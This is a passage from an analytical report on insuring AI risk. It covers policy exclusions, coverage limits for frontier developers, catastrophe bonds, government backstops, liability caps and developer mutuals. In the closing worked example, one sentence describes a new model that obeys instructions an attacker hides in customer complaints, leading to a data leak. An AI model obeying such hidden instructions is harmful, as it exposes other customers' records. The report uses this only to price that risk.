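American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. In the heater case, the insurer can do this fairly easily for CG 40 47, since nobody disputes that an AI agent gave the answer. It would be harder if a shop assistant had checked the answer before passing it on, or if the customer had already decided to use the heater indoors. The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. According to MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage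 in January 2026*, Gallagher also gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing that an employee reviewed and approved. If the structure fails, the insurer can still argue that the loss arose out of AI.

Jones Day replies that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of cover. As of July 2026, no leading case had settled the question, and the insurer may have to pay for lawyers long before one does. ProgramBusiness, in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, notes that an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit when only some of its allegations involve AI. If the injured customer also blames a faulty valve in the heater, the insurer may still have to pay for the trial despite the exclusion. A well-advised customer might even leave AI out of the complaint so that the exclusion doesn't block an insurance payout.

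The exclusion for model suppliers is much harder to prove. Trout and colleagues recommend it because of accumulation risk, and it leaves the client covered for its own mistakes. But the false answer could have come from the model, the software company's instructions to it, a badly scanned manual or a missing safety filter. The insurer starts without the instructions and conversation logs, which the software company holds, or the records of model changes and test results, which the developer holds.

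The insurer could ask the same question many times on the old and new versions of the model, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the old version gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts and the new one gives it 10 times. The chance that the update caused this particular error is then about

(10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 90%.

If the old version had given the dangerous answer 8 times in 10,000, the chance would be only 20%. A civil court usually asks what is more likely than not, so by this reasoning the exclusion applies only if the update more than doubled the error rate. The test also works only if the developer still runs the old version and the software company kept the full conversation.

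The effect of the exclusion also depends on what counts as a failure by the supplier. All models make some mistakes, so if every mistake counts, the exclusion removes most of the cover the client thought it had bought. If only unusual defects count, somebody has to establish the model's normal error rate, which the developer knows best.

The software company has to blame its own work to get its insurer to pay, but it has to blame the model to recover anything from the developer. Since the developer has capped its liability, the company will usually do better financially by blaming its own work.

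A related dispute arises when one fault harms many people. Suppose the agent misstates a warranty to 400 customers, who each lose $5,000, and the policy has a deductible of $10,000 per claim. The insurer pays nothing if these count as 400 separate claims, but $1.99 million if they count as one. The company will want to show that all the errors had one cause, but if that cause was the model, it will also have shown that the exclusion applies.

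Trout and colleagues suggest that policies define what makes several losses a single event, and that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The parties could also agree at the start to keep logs, record every model change and let a neutral laboratory rerun disputed conversations. Policies could instead exclude only losses that follow a public event, such as an outage or a defect that the developer has announced, which would avoid most of the technical argument. But Leung and colleagues, discussing catastrophe bonds, point out that such events may not match the insured losses well. In the heater case, the developer might never announce the fault.

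An underwriter who uses a broad exclusion such as CG 40 47 needs little technical evidence but removes a lot of cover. A narrower exclusion is better for the client, but the underwriter needs evidence that the developer holds.

### Why insurers exclude AI

PYMNTS gives the simplest explanation, that insurers "do not yet know what it costs". If ignorance is the reason, we would expect insurers to drop the exclusion for applicants who can show how they use AI and how often it fails. Insuraviews' analysts expect insurers to offer both blanket exclusions and exclusions with exceptions for AI use that the client discloses and an auditor can check. If such exceptions became widespread, that would be good evidence that ignorance is the reason.

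Insurers might instead exclude AI because they know enough to judge it a bad risk. If so, their claims files would show heavy losses, and they would exclude the worst uses first. Little public evidence supports this. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI products they studied, and specialist insurers sell cover for many of the perils that others exclude. The explanation fits copyright better, because copyright lawsuits are numerous and the settlements are large.

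If insurers are excluding AI because of accumulation, their exclusions should target failures that many clients share and should appear first in the policies that pay the largest losses. About 40% of the generative AI filings that Insuraviews studied were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. Its analysts took this as a sign that insurers were protecting their top layers first. But the Big "I" article also lists exclusion filings of every kind, including those for toxic chemicals and human trafficking. Of the 13,858 filings in the ten lines of insurance it lists, 5,498, also about 40%, were for umbrella and excess policies. AI exclusions therefore don't seem more concentrated in these policies than exclusions in general.

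The standard forms exclude a single chatbot libel as well as a fault that affects thousands of companies. An insurer worried only about accumulation could use a narrower exclusion, but it might choose the broad one because it doubts it could prove that the narrow one applied.

Finally, insurers may be moving AI losses into policies priced to cover them. If so, insurers should be selling the excluded cover separately, and customers should be buying it. The British insurer CFC has added explicit AI wording to seven of its core policy lines, as Risk & Insurance reports in *Worried About AI Risk?*. But Rosanes reports that contractors who lose general liability cover for AI can't buy a replacement from an admitted insurer, meaning one with a state license and state-regulated policy forms. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO restricted cover for cyber losses in general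 liability policies.

A client's broker can ask what it would take to remove the exclusion, and the answer may hint at why the insurer added it. An underwriter who quotes a price is probably moving the cover to another policy, one who asks for test results probably lacks information, and one who offers a sublimit is probably worried about accumulation. A flat refusal is harder to interpret. Lack of information and worry about accumulation fit the public evidence best, but they are difficult to separate because an insurer that doesn't know which model each client uses can't measure its accumulation.

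### Whether the exclusions do harm

The best argument for exclusions is that insurers never agreed to take this risk or charged for it. Lam argues that underwriters who couldn't exclude AI might refuse some customers altogether, leaving them without cover for fires and falls as well. Clear exclusions also let a company know before a loss what its policy doesn't cover. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the company has to find out in court. The cyber precedent is encouraging, since a separate market for cyber insurance grew up after insurers removed hacking from ordinary policies.

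Critics of exclusions argue that cover is disappearing faster than anything is replacing it. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", because insurers are refusing AI risk when they could be setting the standards that would make it insurable. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) finds that even cyber and technology policies, the most relevant of the older kinds, leave companies exposed to significant harms from AI. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary but say they widen the gap. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Most of these critics sell or study insurance for AI, or earn commission by arranging it, though they could still be right about the gap.

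Insurers have a stronger case for stating whether policies cover AI than for the exclusion wording they have chosen. An AI agent that advises the public is a new risk, and its maker can reasonably buy a separate policy for it. A builder who uses AI to draft one estimate is mostly the same risk as before, yet an exclusion worded "arising out of" may apply to both. Jones Day suggests that clients negotiate an exception for incidental use. That would help large companies, which have lawyers to ask for it, but a small builder is more likely to learn about the exclusion after somebody has been hurt.

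## Setting limits and deciding whether a frontier developer can be covered

After choosing the exclusions, the underwriter sets the policy's limit. A few million dollars is enough for most businesses, but a frontier developer can face claims for billions. Whether the insurance is useful to the developer therefore depends largely on the limit.

### What developers have now

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the figure and treats $300 million as the most that insurers might pay. CSIS was still using the figure in September 2026. Brokers usually assemble this much cover from many insurers, each covering part of it. If each insurer would risk $10 million on OpenAI, Aon would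 have needed 30 of them to reach $300 million.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times that amount. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay for all of it. *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) says it was still unclear in May how much Anthropic had paid from its own funds.

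On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarises the warning as a possible lack of "capacity or expertise". Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. The warning is therefore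 not an estimate, but it does identify two separate possible shortages, one of capacity and one of expertise.

Developers can also pay for losses themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI has considered drawing on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the company still pays for its own losses and no outside insurer examines the risk.

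Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A $300 million claim would take about 0.2% of that, though Anthropic can't reserve the whole sum for lawsuits because it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Still, a company this rich has little need to insure against losses that insurers can afford to pay, and insurers mostly could not pay for the losses it could not survive.

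### How an underwriter arrives at a limit

An insurer can set a limit without knowing how likely a loss is, by deciding how much it is willing to lose. Suppose it will risk no more than $100 million on the failure of any one model. It already insures 60 companies that use the developer's model, each with a $1 million sublimit for AI losses. If the developer itself applies for cover, the insurer has

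$100 million − 60 × $1 million = $40 million

left to offer. The insurer needs no view on the quality of the model to do this sum, but it does need to know which model each of its clients uses. An insurer that doesn't know could offer the developer $40 million and later discover that 200 of its clients depended on the same model.

The underwriter must also decide whether lawyers' fees count towards the limit. A developer fighting dozens of lawsuits could spend much of a $40 million limit on fees before it lost a case. The underwriter should also consider the developer's indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed some with no cap. The policy limit caps what the insurer pays towards these, but the developer still owes the rest.

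### Berliner's nine tests

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine tests of insurability in 1982, and the industry still uses them. In October 2025 the Geneva Association applied them to businesses that use generative AI. CSIS counts three of the tests as failed, five as under strain and one as passed.

CSIS is inconsistent about which three criteria failed, and one of its lists includes loss frequency. In its summary, the Geneva Association singles out maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry, which matches CSIS's fuller discussion. The Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for debate.

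A frontier developer differs from an underwriter's usual clients. The answers below are judgements, and they depend on whether the underwriter is considering an ordinary claim, such as a defamation suit, or a catastrophe.

| Berliner's test | Ordinary claims against a developer | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness: do losses happen by chance? | Only partly, because the developer chooses its data and release dates | Doubtful, because an attacker may choose the moment |
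| Maximum possible loss: can insurers survive the worst case? | Yes, with a limit | No |
| Average loss: is a typical claim moderate? | Sometimes, but amounts vary enormously | No |
| Loss frequency: are there enough losses to learn from? | Lawsuits are numerous, but the defendants are few | No |
| Information asymmetry: do both sides know roughly the same? | No, though inspection would help | No, and neither side knows enough |
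| Adequate premiums: can the price cover the insurer's costs and still attract buyers? | Probably | Not if one insurer carries the loss alone |
| Acceptable limits: is there enough cover to be useful? | For the smaller claims | No |
| Public policy: does society accept the cover? | Yes, if it leaves out deliberate harm | Disputed, because cover could encourage recklessness |
| Legal permissibility: does the law allow the cover, and is liability clear? | Yes, though copyright law is unsettled | Unclear, because no court has decided such a case |

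Developers have more trouble than their customers meeting the requirement that insured losses be random. The Geneva Association is concerned that many businesses don't test their AI systematically, so nobody can tell whether its failures are random. Developers test far more, but some of their largest losses result from their own decisions, such as Anthropic's settlement over downloading pirated books. Insurers are wary of covering such losses.

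Average loss may be less of a problem than the Association rated it. CSIS illustrates the range of losses with the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada was ordered to pay, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It concludes that premiums are guesses. But these are four different kinds of loss, and the Google figure is only what the plaintiff is seeking. An insurer would price a fraud and a copyright suit separately, as it does for human employees. A $10 million limit would also cap the insurer's payment at $10 million for each of the three larger amounts.

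For ordinary claims, a developer as large as Anthropic can afford almost any premium on a $50 million policy. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Geneva Association's worry about affordability is for small businesses, which it fears won't be able to pay the high premiums that uncertainty brings.

To address information asymmetry, the Association recommends that insurers require audits, certificates and incident reports as conditions of cover. A frontier developer could meet these conditions more easily than a small business, provided it was willing to show the insurer what it hides from competitors. Insurers can therefore reasonably cover a frontier developer for ordinary claims, up to a limit they can afford to lose. The tests alone don't determine whether a risk can be covered. In 1957, the pools sold $60 million of cover for nuclear reactors,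 which would have failed several of the tests.

### A loss that everyone understands

To see why expertise can't replace capacity, suppose that insurers, the developer and every outside expert agree on a risk. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the developer causes a loss of $50 billion, and otherwise nothing happens. Nobody is hiding anything. The expected loss is

$50,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $50 million a year.

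An insurer that promises to pay $50 billion needs to have $50 billion. Investors might want a return of 12% for putting that much money at risk. If the insurer earns 4% by keeping it in government bonds, the other 8% has to come from the premium:

$50,000,000,000 × 0.08 = $4 billion a year.

Before any expenses, the premium is therefore $4.05 billion, or 81 times the expected loss. A developer would probably rather keep the money.

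Better knowledge of the odds would hardly change this. If research showed that the chance was only 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would halve, but the premium would fall by just 0.6%. If the chance turned out to be 1 in 100, ten times the original estimate, the premium would rise by only 11%. Proof that a safeguard kept the loss below $25 billion would be much more valuable, saving about $2 billion a year in capital costs. For very large risks, insurers would therefore gain more from studying how far a failure can spread than how often it will happen.

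### Spreading the loss

Reinsurers don't hold separate money for every disaster they cover, because the disasters rarely happen together. Suppose one company covers 100 separate risks, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion loss. They might be earthquakes and storms in different parts of the world, plus one AI developer. The chance that three or more strike in the same year is about 1 in 6,650. If the company accepts that chance of failing, it needs enough capital for only two losses, or $100 billion. That costs $8 billion a year, which is $80 million for each risk. Adding the expected loss gives

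$80 million + $50 million = $130 million.

The same cover would cost $4.05 billion if an insurer carried it alone. Sharing the risk cuts the price by 97% without any new information about AI.

This works only if the risks are independent. If all 100 depended on the same AI model and failed together, the company would need the full $50 billion for each of them, and the price would go back to $4.05 billion. Trout and colleagues' figure of three developers behind more than 80% of deployments puts a floor under the cost. At least one of the three must supply about 27% of the market. An insurer whose customers resemble the market needs enough capital to survive the failure of that model, however many customers it has. For a $10 million policy, the yearly cost of the capital is

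$10,000,000 × 0.27 × 0.08 = $216,000.

That is almost as much as the refund company's entire premium of $250,000, and it pays for only one kind of failure. It also assumes the worst case, in which every customer loses its full limit. If customers lost a tenth of their limits on average, the cost would be about $22,000. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost insurers at most about $1.5 billion, so insurers can survive some shared failures.

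CSIS concludes that shared models turn a pool of a thousand clients into one large client. This is true of defects in the model itself, but insurers can still spread losses across clients when the cause is a badly scanned manual or a careless approval step.

Pooling AI risk with earthquake and storm risks is more promising, but an AI catastrophe might also affect an insurer's other business. The Geneva Association points out that AI losses could reach many lines of insurance at once. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. The insurer's investments would probably fall in value just as the claims arrived.

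### Proposals for the top layers

Several proposals would bring in money from outside the insurance industry or reduce the amount anyone has to pay. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Someone must decide when each proposal applies and what it costs.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether it pays | Who sets the price | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
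| Catastrophe bond | A court, or whoever measures the event named in the bond | Investors, perhaps guided by a safety rating | Which event signals a catastrophe, and how safe each developer is |
| Government backstop | An official named in the law | Lawmakers, who may charge nothing in advance | Whether AI caused the losses, and which losses belong together |
| Legal cap on liability | Courts, which apply the cap to damages | Nobody, so victims bear the excess unless the state steps in | How much developers and insurers can pay |

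### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting for AI the catastrophe bonds that insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond to investors and keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money is set aside in advance, the payout would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

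AI Frontiers estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average, and would want another four to six times that as a reward for the uncertainty. The coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The five companies would share that cover, which is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be far below $50 billion.

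The 2% figure is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 0.1%, the same formula would give a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%, and $50 million would buy $7 billion to $10 billion of cover. Investors would probably refuse such a small return on a danger that nobody can measure. The probability matters much more here than in the earlier example, because bond investors risk only a small part of their money on any one disaster and ask for a multiple of the expected loss.

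AI Frontiers proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, built from the work of independent evaluators such as METR, to set different prices for different developers. Safer developers would pay a smaller surcharge. Investors would decide the general price level, so they wouldn't all need to understand AI, but they would have to trust the people behind the index. Developers would also have to publish measures of their risk and submit to audits. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so it may not agree to publish much for bond investors.

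Choosing the trigger, the event that releases the money, is just as hard. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but might take years. It could pay when a specified event is measured, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. That would be quicker, but someone would have to know in advance which events lead to disasters, and the developer might hold the only logs showing that one had happened. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry passed a set total, which avoids arguments about which developer was to blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, with a measured event moving the money into escrow and a court ruling releasing it.

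If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the failed sale would be hard to interpret. AI Frontiers argues that it would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but disagreement among experts also raises prices, and investors might refuse because they expect AI shares to crash in the same week as the bond pays out.

### What terrorism insurance shows about government backstops

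Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it. After the attacks, reinsurers stopped covering it and insurers began to exclude it. Trout and colleagues write that this halted construction and grounded aviation, because lenders would not finance tall buildings without insurance and airlines could not fly without it.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would share the cost of a large attack. Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays an amount equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, as long as the industry's losses exceed $200 million. The total for any year cannot exceed $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums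 that lost $2 billion would pay

$200 million + 0.20 × $1,800 million = $560 million,

and the government would pay the other $1.44 billion.

Cover became available again because the Act reduced the most that insurers could lose, which had been the main obstacle. Nobody had learned to predict terrorists' plans, but there was hardly any information gap, since the owner of a skyscraper knew no more about the next attack than its insurer did. A backstop could bring capital into the AI market in the same way, but because AI developers know more than their insurers, the insurers below the backstop would still struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

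The government charges nothing in advance for its share, though it can recover money later through surcharges on policies. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues consider this a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Britain's Pool Re, created in 1993 after IRA bombings in London led reinsurers to withdraw, charges the insurers that use it. A government that wanted to charge AI developers according to their risk would face the same information gap as a private underwriter.

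CSIS prefers to build on the Price-Anderson Act, under which the nuclear industry pays for a large layer of losses before the government pays. In the version that Trout and colleagues sketch for AI, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions. The first layer alone is larger than the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. But developers would lose a lot of their own money before taxpayers lost any, so they would have a reason to prevent disasters and monitor one another.

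The trigger would be harder to define than for nuclear power or terrorism. As CSIS points out, there are only about a hundred American reactors, one agency regulates them, and their locations are known. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies with nothing else in common. Somebody would have to decide which losses the model caused and whether those losses counted as one event.

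In the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary certifies that an attack qualifies. Even certification can be contentious, and the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. For an AI failure, the secretary would need technical investigators with access to the developer's records. CSIS uses the dispute over whether NotPetya was an act of war as a warning about unclear wording. That dispute kept Merck's claim in court until January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

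The existing terrorism programme is unsuitable because it wouldn't cover losses from a model that fails by accident. It can apply to a cyberattack, but only if the secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, told the Treasury in May that the programme doesn't suit cyber risk in general. It recommended a separate programme that would start paying once total losses passed a set threshold, make insurers bear part of each loss, cap the government's liability and let taxpayers recover their money.

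Some experts doubt that AI needs a government backstop. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insurability to "prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as CSIS quotes them. CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if they were right, because it would never pay out. That overlooks moral hazard. Developers and insurers might take bigger risks because they expected the government to pay, even if it never had to. CSIS is more convincing when it advises Congress to prepare the law now but wait for incident data before committing money. Preparing early could avoid a delay like the one after September 2001, when builders waited 14 months for the terrorism law.

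### Caps on liability

A cap on liability limits what a developer can owe, so it limits what an insurer might have to pay. In the earlier example, suppose the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion. An insurer carrying the risk alone would need $10 billion of capital instead of $50 billion, and the cost of that capital would fall from $4 billion to $800 million a year. The catastrophe would still do $50 billion of damage, so victims would go without $40 billion of compensation unless the government paid it.

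A liability cap requires less technical knowledge than a bond or a backstop. Lawmakers need to know roughly how much developers and insurers can pay, and courts can apply the cap without a special trigger. The drawback is harder to see because losses above the cap fall on people who never agreed to bear the risk. A developer also has less reason to prevent a $50 billion loss if it can never owe more than $10 billion.

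The Price-Anderson Act originally capped liability at the amount that insurers and the government together promised to pay. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance like that required of nuclear operators, partly because insurers would then examine the developers. However, governments could not require more coverage than insurers were willing to sell, which current evidence suggests is only a few hundred million dollars.

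Lawmakers could instead offer a liability cap as a reward for passing a government review. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies whose antiterrorism products the government has vetted. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to open their records. Officials would also have to judge whether a frontier model was safe enough to deserve protection, which is harder than anything an underwriter has to decide before offering a $40 million limit.

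## Bringing technical expertise to the insurer's side

Even for that $40 million limit, an insurer needs advice from someone who understands the model, and its cyber specialists may not be the right people to ask. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally coded 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). One person's reading of press reports is a rough measure, but the reason for the result is simple. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can establish who is using a refund agent but not whether the refund is right.

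Insurers can get the missing expertise in several ways, and each puts the knowledge and the losses in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | Who bears the loss | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist managing general agent | Its own testers and underwriters | Mostly the insurers behind it | It earns commission on policies whose claims others pay |
| An insurer's or reinsurer's own team | Its employees | The same company | Small, though sales staff may press for a yes |
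| Usage data from the model company | The model company | The client's insurer | The model company may have caused the loss, and it earns more when clients use more AI |
| Pooled claims data | Each insurer, in part | Each insurer, on its own policies | Everyone gains by reading the pool and withholding its own files |
| A mutual owned by developers | The members' engineers | All the members | The inspectors work for rivals |

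### Specialist firms and reinsurers' own teams

AIUC ties the price and availability of its cover to an agent's results on AIUC-1, according to Insurance Journal. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy for ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents, that covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC advertises limits of up to $50 million, backed by other insurers.

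Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". That is true for the client, whose premium depends on the audit. A managing general agent's incentive is weaker. If it earns a flat 20% commission, a $250,000 policy brings it $50,000, even if the insurers behind it later pay a $10 million claim. Insurers often reduce this problem by paying part of the commission only if the policies are profitable.

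Armilla also assesses a client's AI before offering cover, which gives it a baseline for judging whether the system later got worse. Testudo focuses more on lawsuits, tracking American litigation over generative AI and insuring companies that use the technology against such claims. Its records should help it estimate what a claim will cost, but it can't tell from them how often a particular client's agent fails.

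Munich Re, a reinsurer, uses its own staff to evaluate AI tools and its own capital to insure their performance. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re insures after evaluating it. A poor evaluation would cost Munich Re money directly, so it has good reason to do the work well. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that narrow performance guarantees like this can work, but point out that they don't cover the safety risks that most advocates of liability insurance have in mind.

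The cost of testing is the obstacle for small clients. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a new policy for small and medium-sized firms. If such a firm pays a premium of $5,000, no insurer can spend $20,000 examining its AI agent, so the insurer will need either cheap automated tests or a crude price.

A San Francisco startup called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Using its own money would remove most of the managing general agent's conflict of interest. But Harbor has just raised $10 million, and one full claim on a policy like the refund company's would use up all of it. To grow, it will probably need other insurers' capital, which would bring the conflict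 back.

### Usage data from the model companies

A model company already holds much of what an underwriter would like to know during the policy. Trout and colleagues list data it could share, with the client's permission, such as

- which version of the model the client is using
- which outside tools the client's agent calls, and how often it moves money or changes records
- whether the client has switched off the content filter
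- how often the model company blocks the client's requests
- whether the agent's work is spreading into new areas, for example from customer support to financial advice.

Cyber insurers have made similar arrangements with cloud companies. For AI, Trout and colleagues see such arrangements as a second stage, after insurers have learned from a few years of frequent audits which signals predict losses. Without that experience, an underwriter might receive thousands of figures a day and not know which ones matter.

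The model company's data also have gaps. Trout and colleagues say that most product makers keep a backup model from another supplier. If a client moves half its work to the backup, the first supplier sees only a fall in use, which could look like a fall in risk. A client that runs an open model on its own computers sends no data to a supplier.

The supplier also has a reason to withhold records showing that its model caused a loss, because they could support a lawsuit against it. The data-sharing agreement should therefore specify in advance which records the supplier must hand over.

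### Pooled claims and incidents

Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies like the refund company, each with a 1% chance a year of a serious data leak. It should expect two leaks a year, but in about one year out of seven it will see none. If ten such insurers pooled their records, they would expect 20 leaks a year between them, enough to start comparing causes.

Cyber insurers guarded such records as an advantage over their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage is smaller in AI because data lose their value within months. They also argue that a hallucination rate is less sensitive than a security weakness because it can't help an attacker. But the short life of the data could also discourage sharing, since an insurer may want to use them before anyone else sees them.

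A pool also contains only what somebody noticed. An agent can run normally while producing plausible but wrong answers, so the client may have nothing to report. Near misses are even harder to collect. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers can be persuaded to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. For the rest, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. CSIS recommends something similar and says it is the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the other three depend on.

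### A mutual owned by the developers

Frontier developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout proposes one modeled on what American nuclear operators built after Three Mile Island. AI companies would pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity.

A presidential commission found that the industry had failed to learn from a similar but milder malfunction at another plant 18 months before the accident. It urged the operators to set and police their own standards. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade what they find. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of its member companies, so a company that runs a plant badly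 is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion matters most to it.

In 1980, nuclear plant operators set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers damage to members' plants and the cost of long shutdowns. NEIL requires members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. It therefore gets most of its technical knowledge from INPO, and because it is a mutual, every member helps pay for a bad operator's losses.

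Peer pressure did not always work quickly. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The threat from the regulator probably gave INPO's criticism much of its force.

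American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Trout reports that critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. INPO and NEIL probably helped, but the regulator also tightened its rules, operators trained their staff better, and everyone gained experience. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without a mutual.

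AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. A disaster at one company could turn the public and lawmakers against all of them, and safety research by one can benefit the others. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, which would give it the expertise ordinary insurers lack.

But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility in Georgia lost no business by teaching one in Illinois how to run a reactor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one of them might see a rival's unreleased model. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that could help other developers, so it would probably not show that evidence to those developers' employees. The mutual could hire permanent inspectors and bar them from joining a member company for some years, though it would have to recruit them from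 the same small pool of experts. Members might also agree to inspect one another leniently, or use an inspection to delay a competitor's launch.

Size is another difference. By Trout and colleagues' figures, the law makes nuclear operators jointly responsible for about $13 billion of damage beyond what ordinary insurance covers. Spread over roughly a hundred reactors, that is $130 million each. Five AI developers would owe

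$13 billion ÷ 5 = $2.6 billion each.

That would give each developer strong reasons both to inspect the others and not to join. NEIL is also a better precedent for inspection than for the cover Trout has in mind. It pays mainly for members' own losses, whereas an AI mutual would pay for harm to other people. For nuclear plants, a separate pool of ordinary insurers covers harm to others.

American law would allow much of this cooperation, since it exempts insurance from many antitrust rules. Trout notes that the exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out an AI company that wanted to join.

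### One policy year with a new model

The refund company's policy begins on January 1. As before, the expected loss is $150,000 and the premium is $250,000. This time the policy requires a new test whenever the model changes and lets the insurer adjust the terms afterwards, whereas an ordinary policy would fix the price for the year.

On April 1 the developer withdraws the old model, and the company moves its agent to the new one. Usage data show the change the same day, and testers spend April repeating the January tests. The new model handles receipts better, so the underwriter halves the chance of a $500,000 run of mistaken refunds, from 10% to 5%. But it more often obeys instructions that an attacker hides in a long complaint, and the underwriter raises the chance of a $10 million data leak from 1% to 3%. The expected loss for a full year is now

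0.05 × $500,000 + 0.03 × $10,000,000 = $325,000.

A test that counted only wrong refunds would have supported a discount. On May 1, with eight months left, the insurer offers the company three choices.

| Choice | Expected loss, full-year rate | Change in premium for eight months, before loading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent and the cover as they are | $325,000 | $117,000 more |
| Limit cover for data leaks to $3 million | $115,000 | $23,000 less |
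| Stop the part of the agent that reads complaints from opening other customers' records, and test again | $125,000, if the chance of a leak returns to 1% | $17,000 less |

The repair is the best choice unless it costs a great deal. The lower limit saves slightly more premium, but it leaves the company to pay most of a $10 million leak. If nobody had noticed the new model before renewal, the insurer would have carried nine months of extra risk, worth about $131,000, which is more than its whole loading of $100,000.

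Relying on only one of the arrangements could have gone wrong in different ways.

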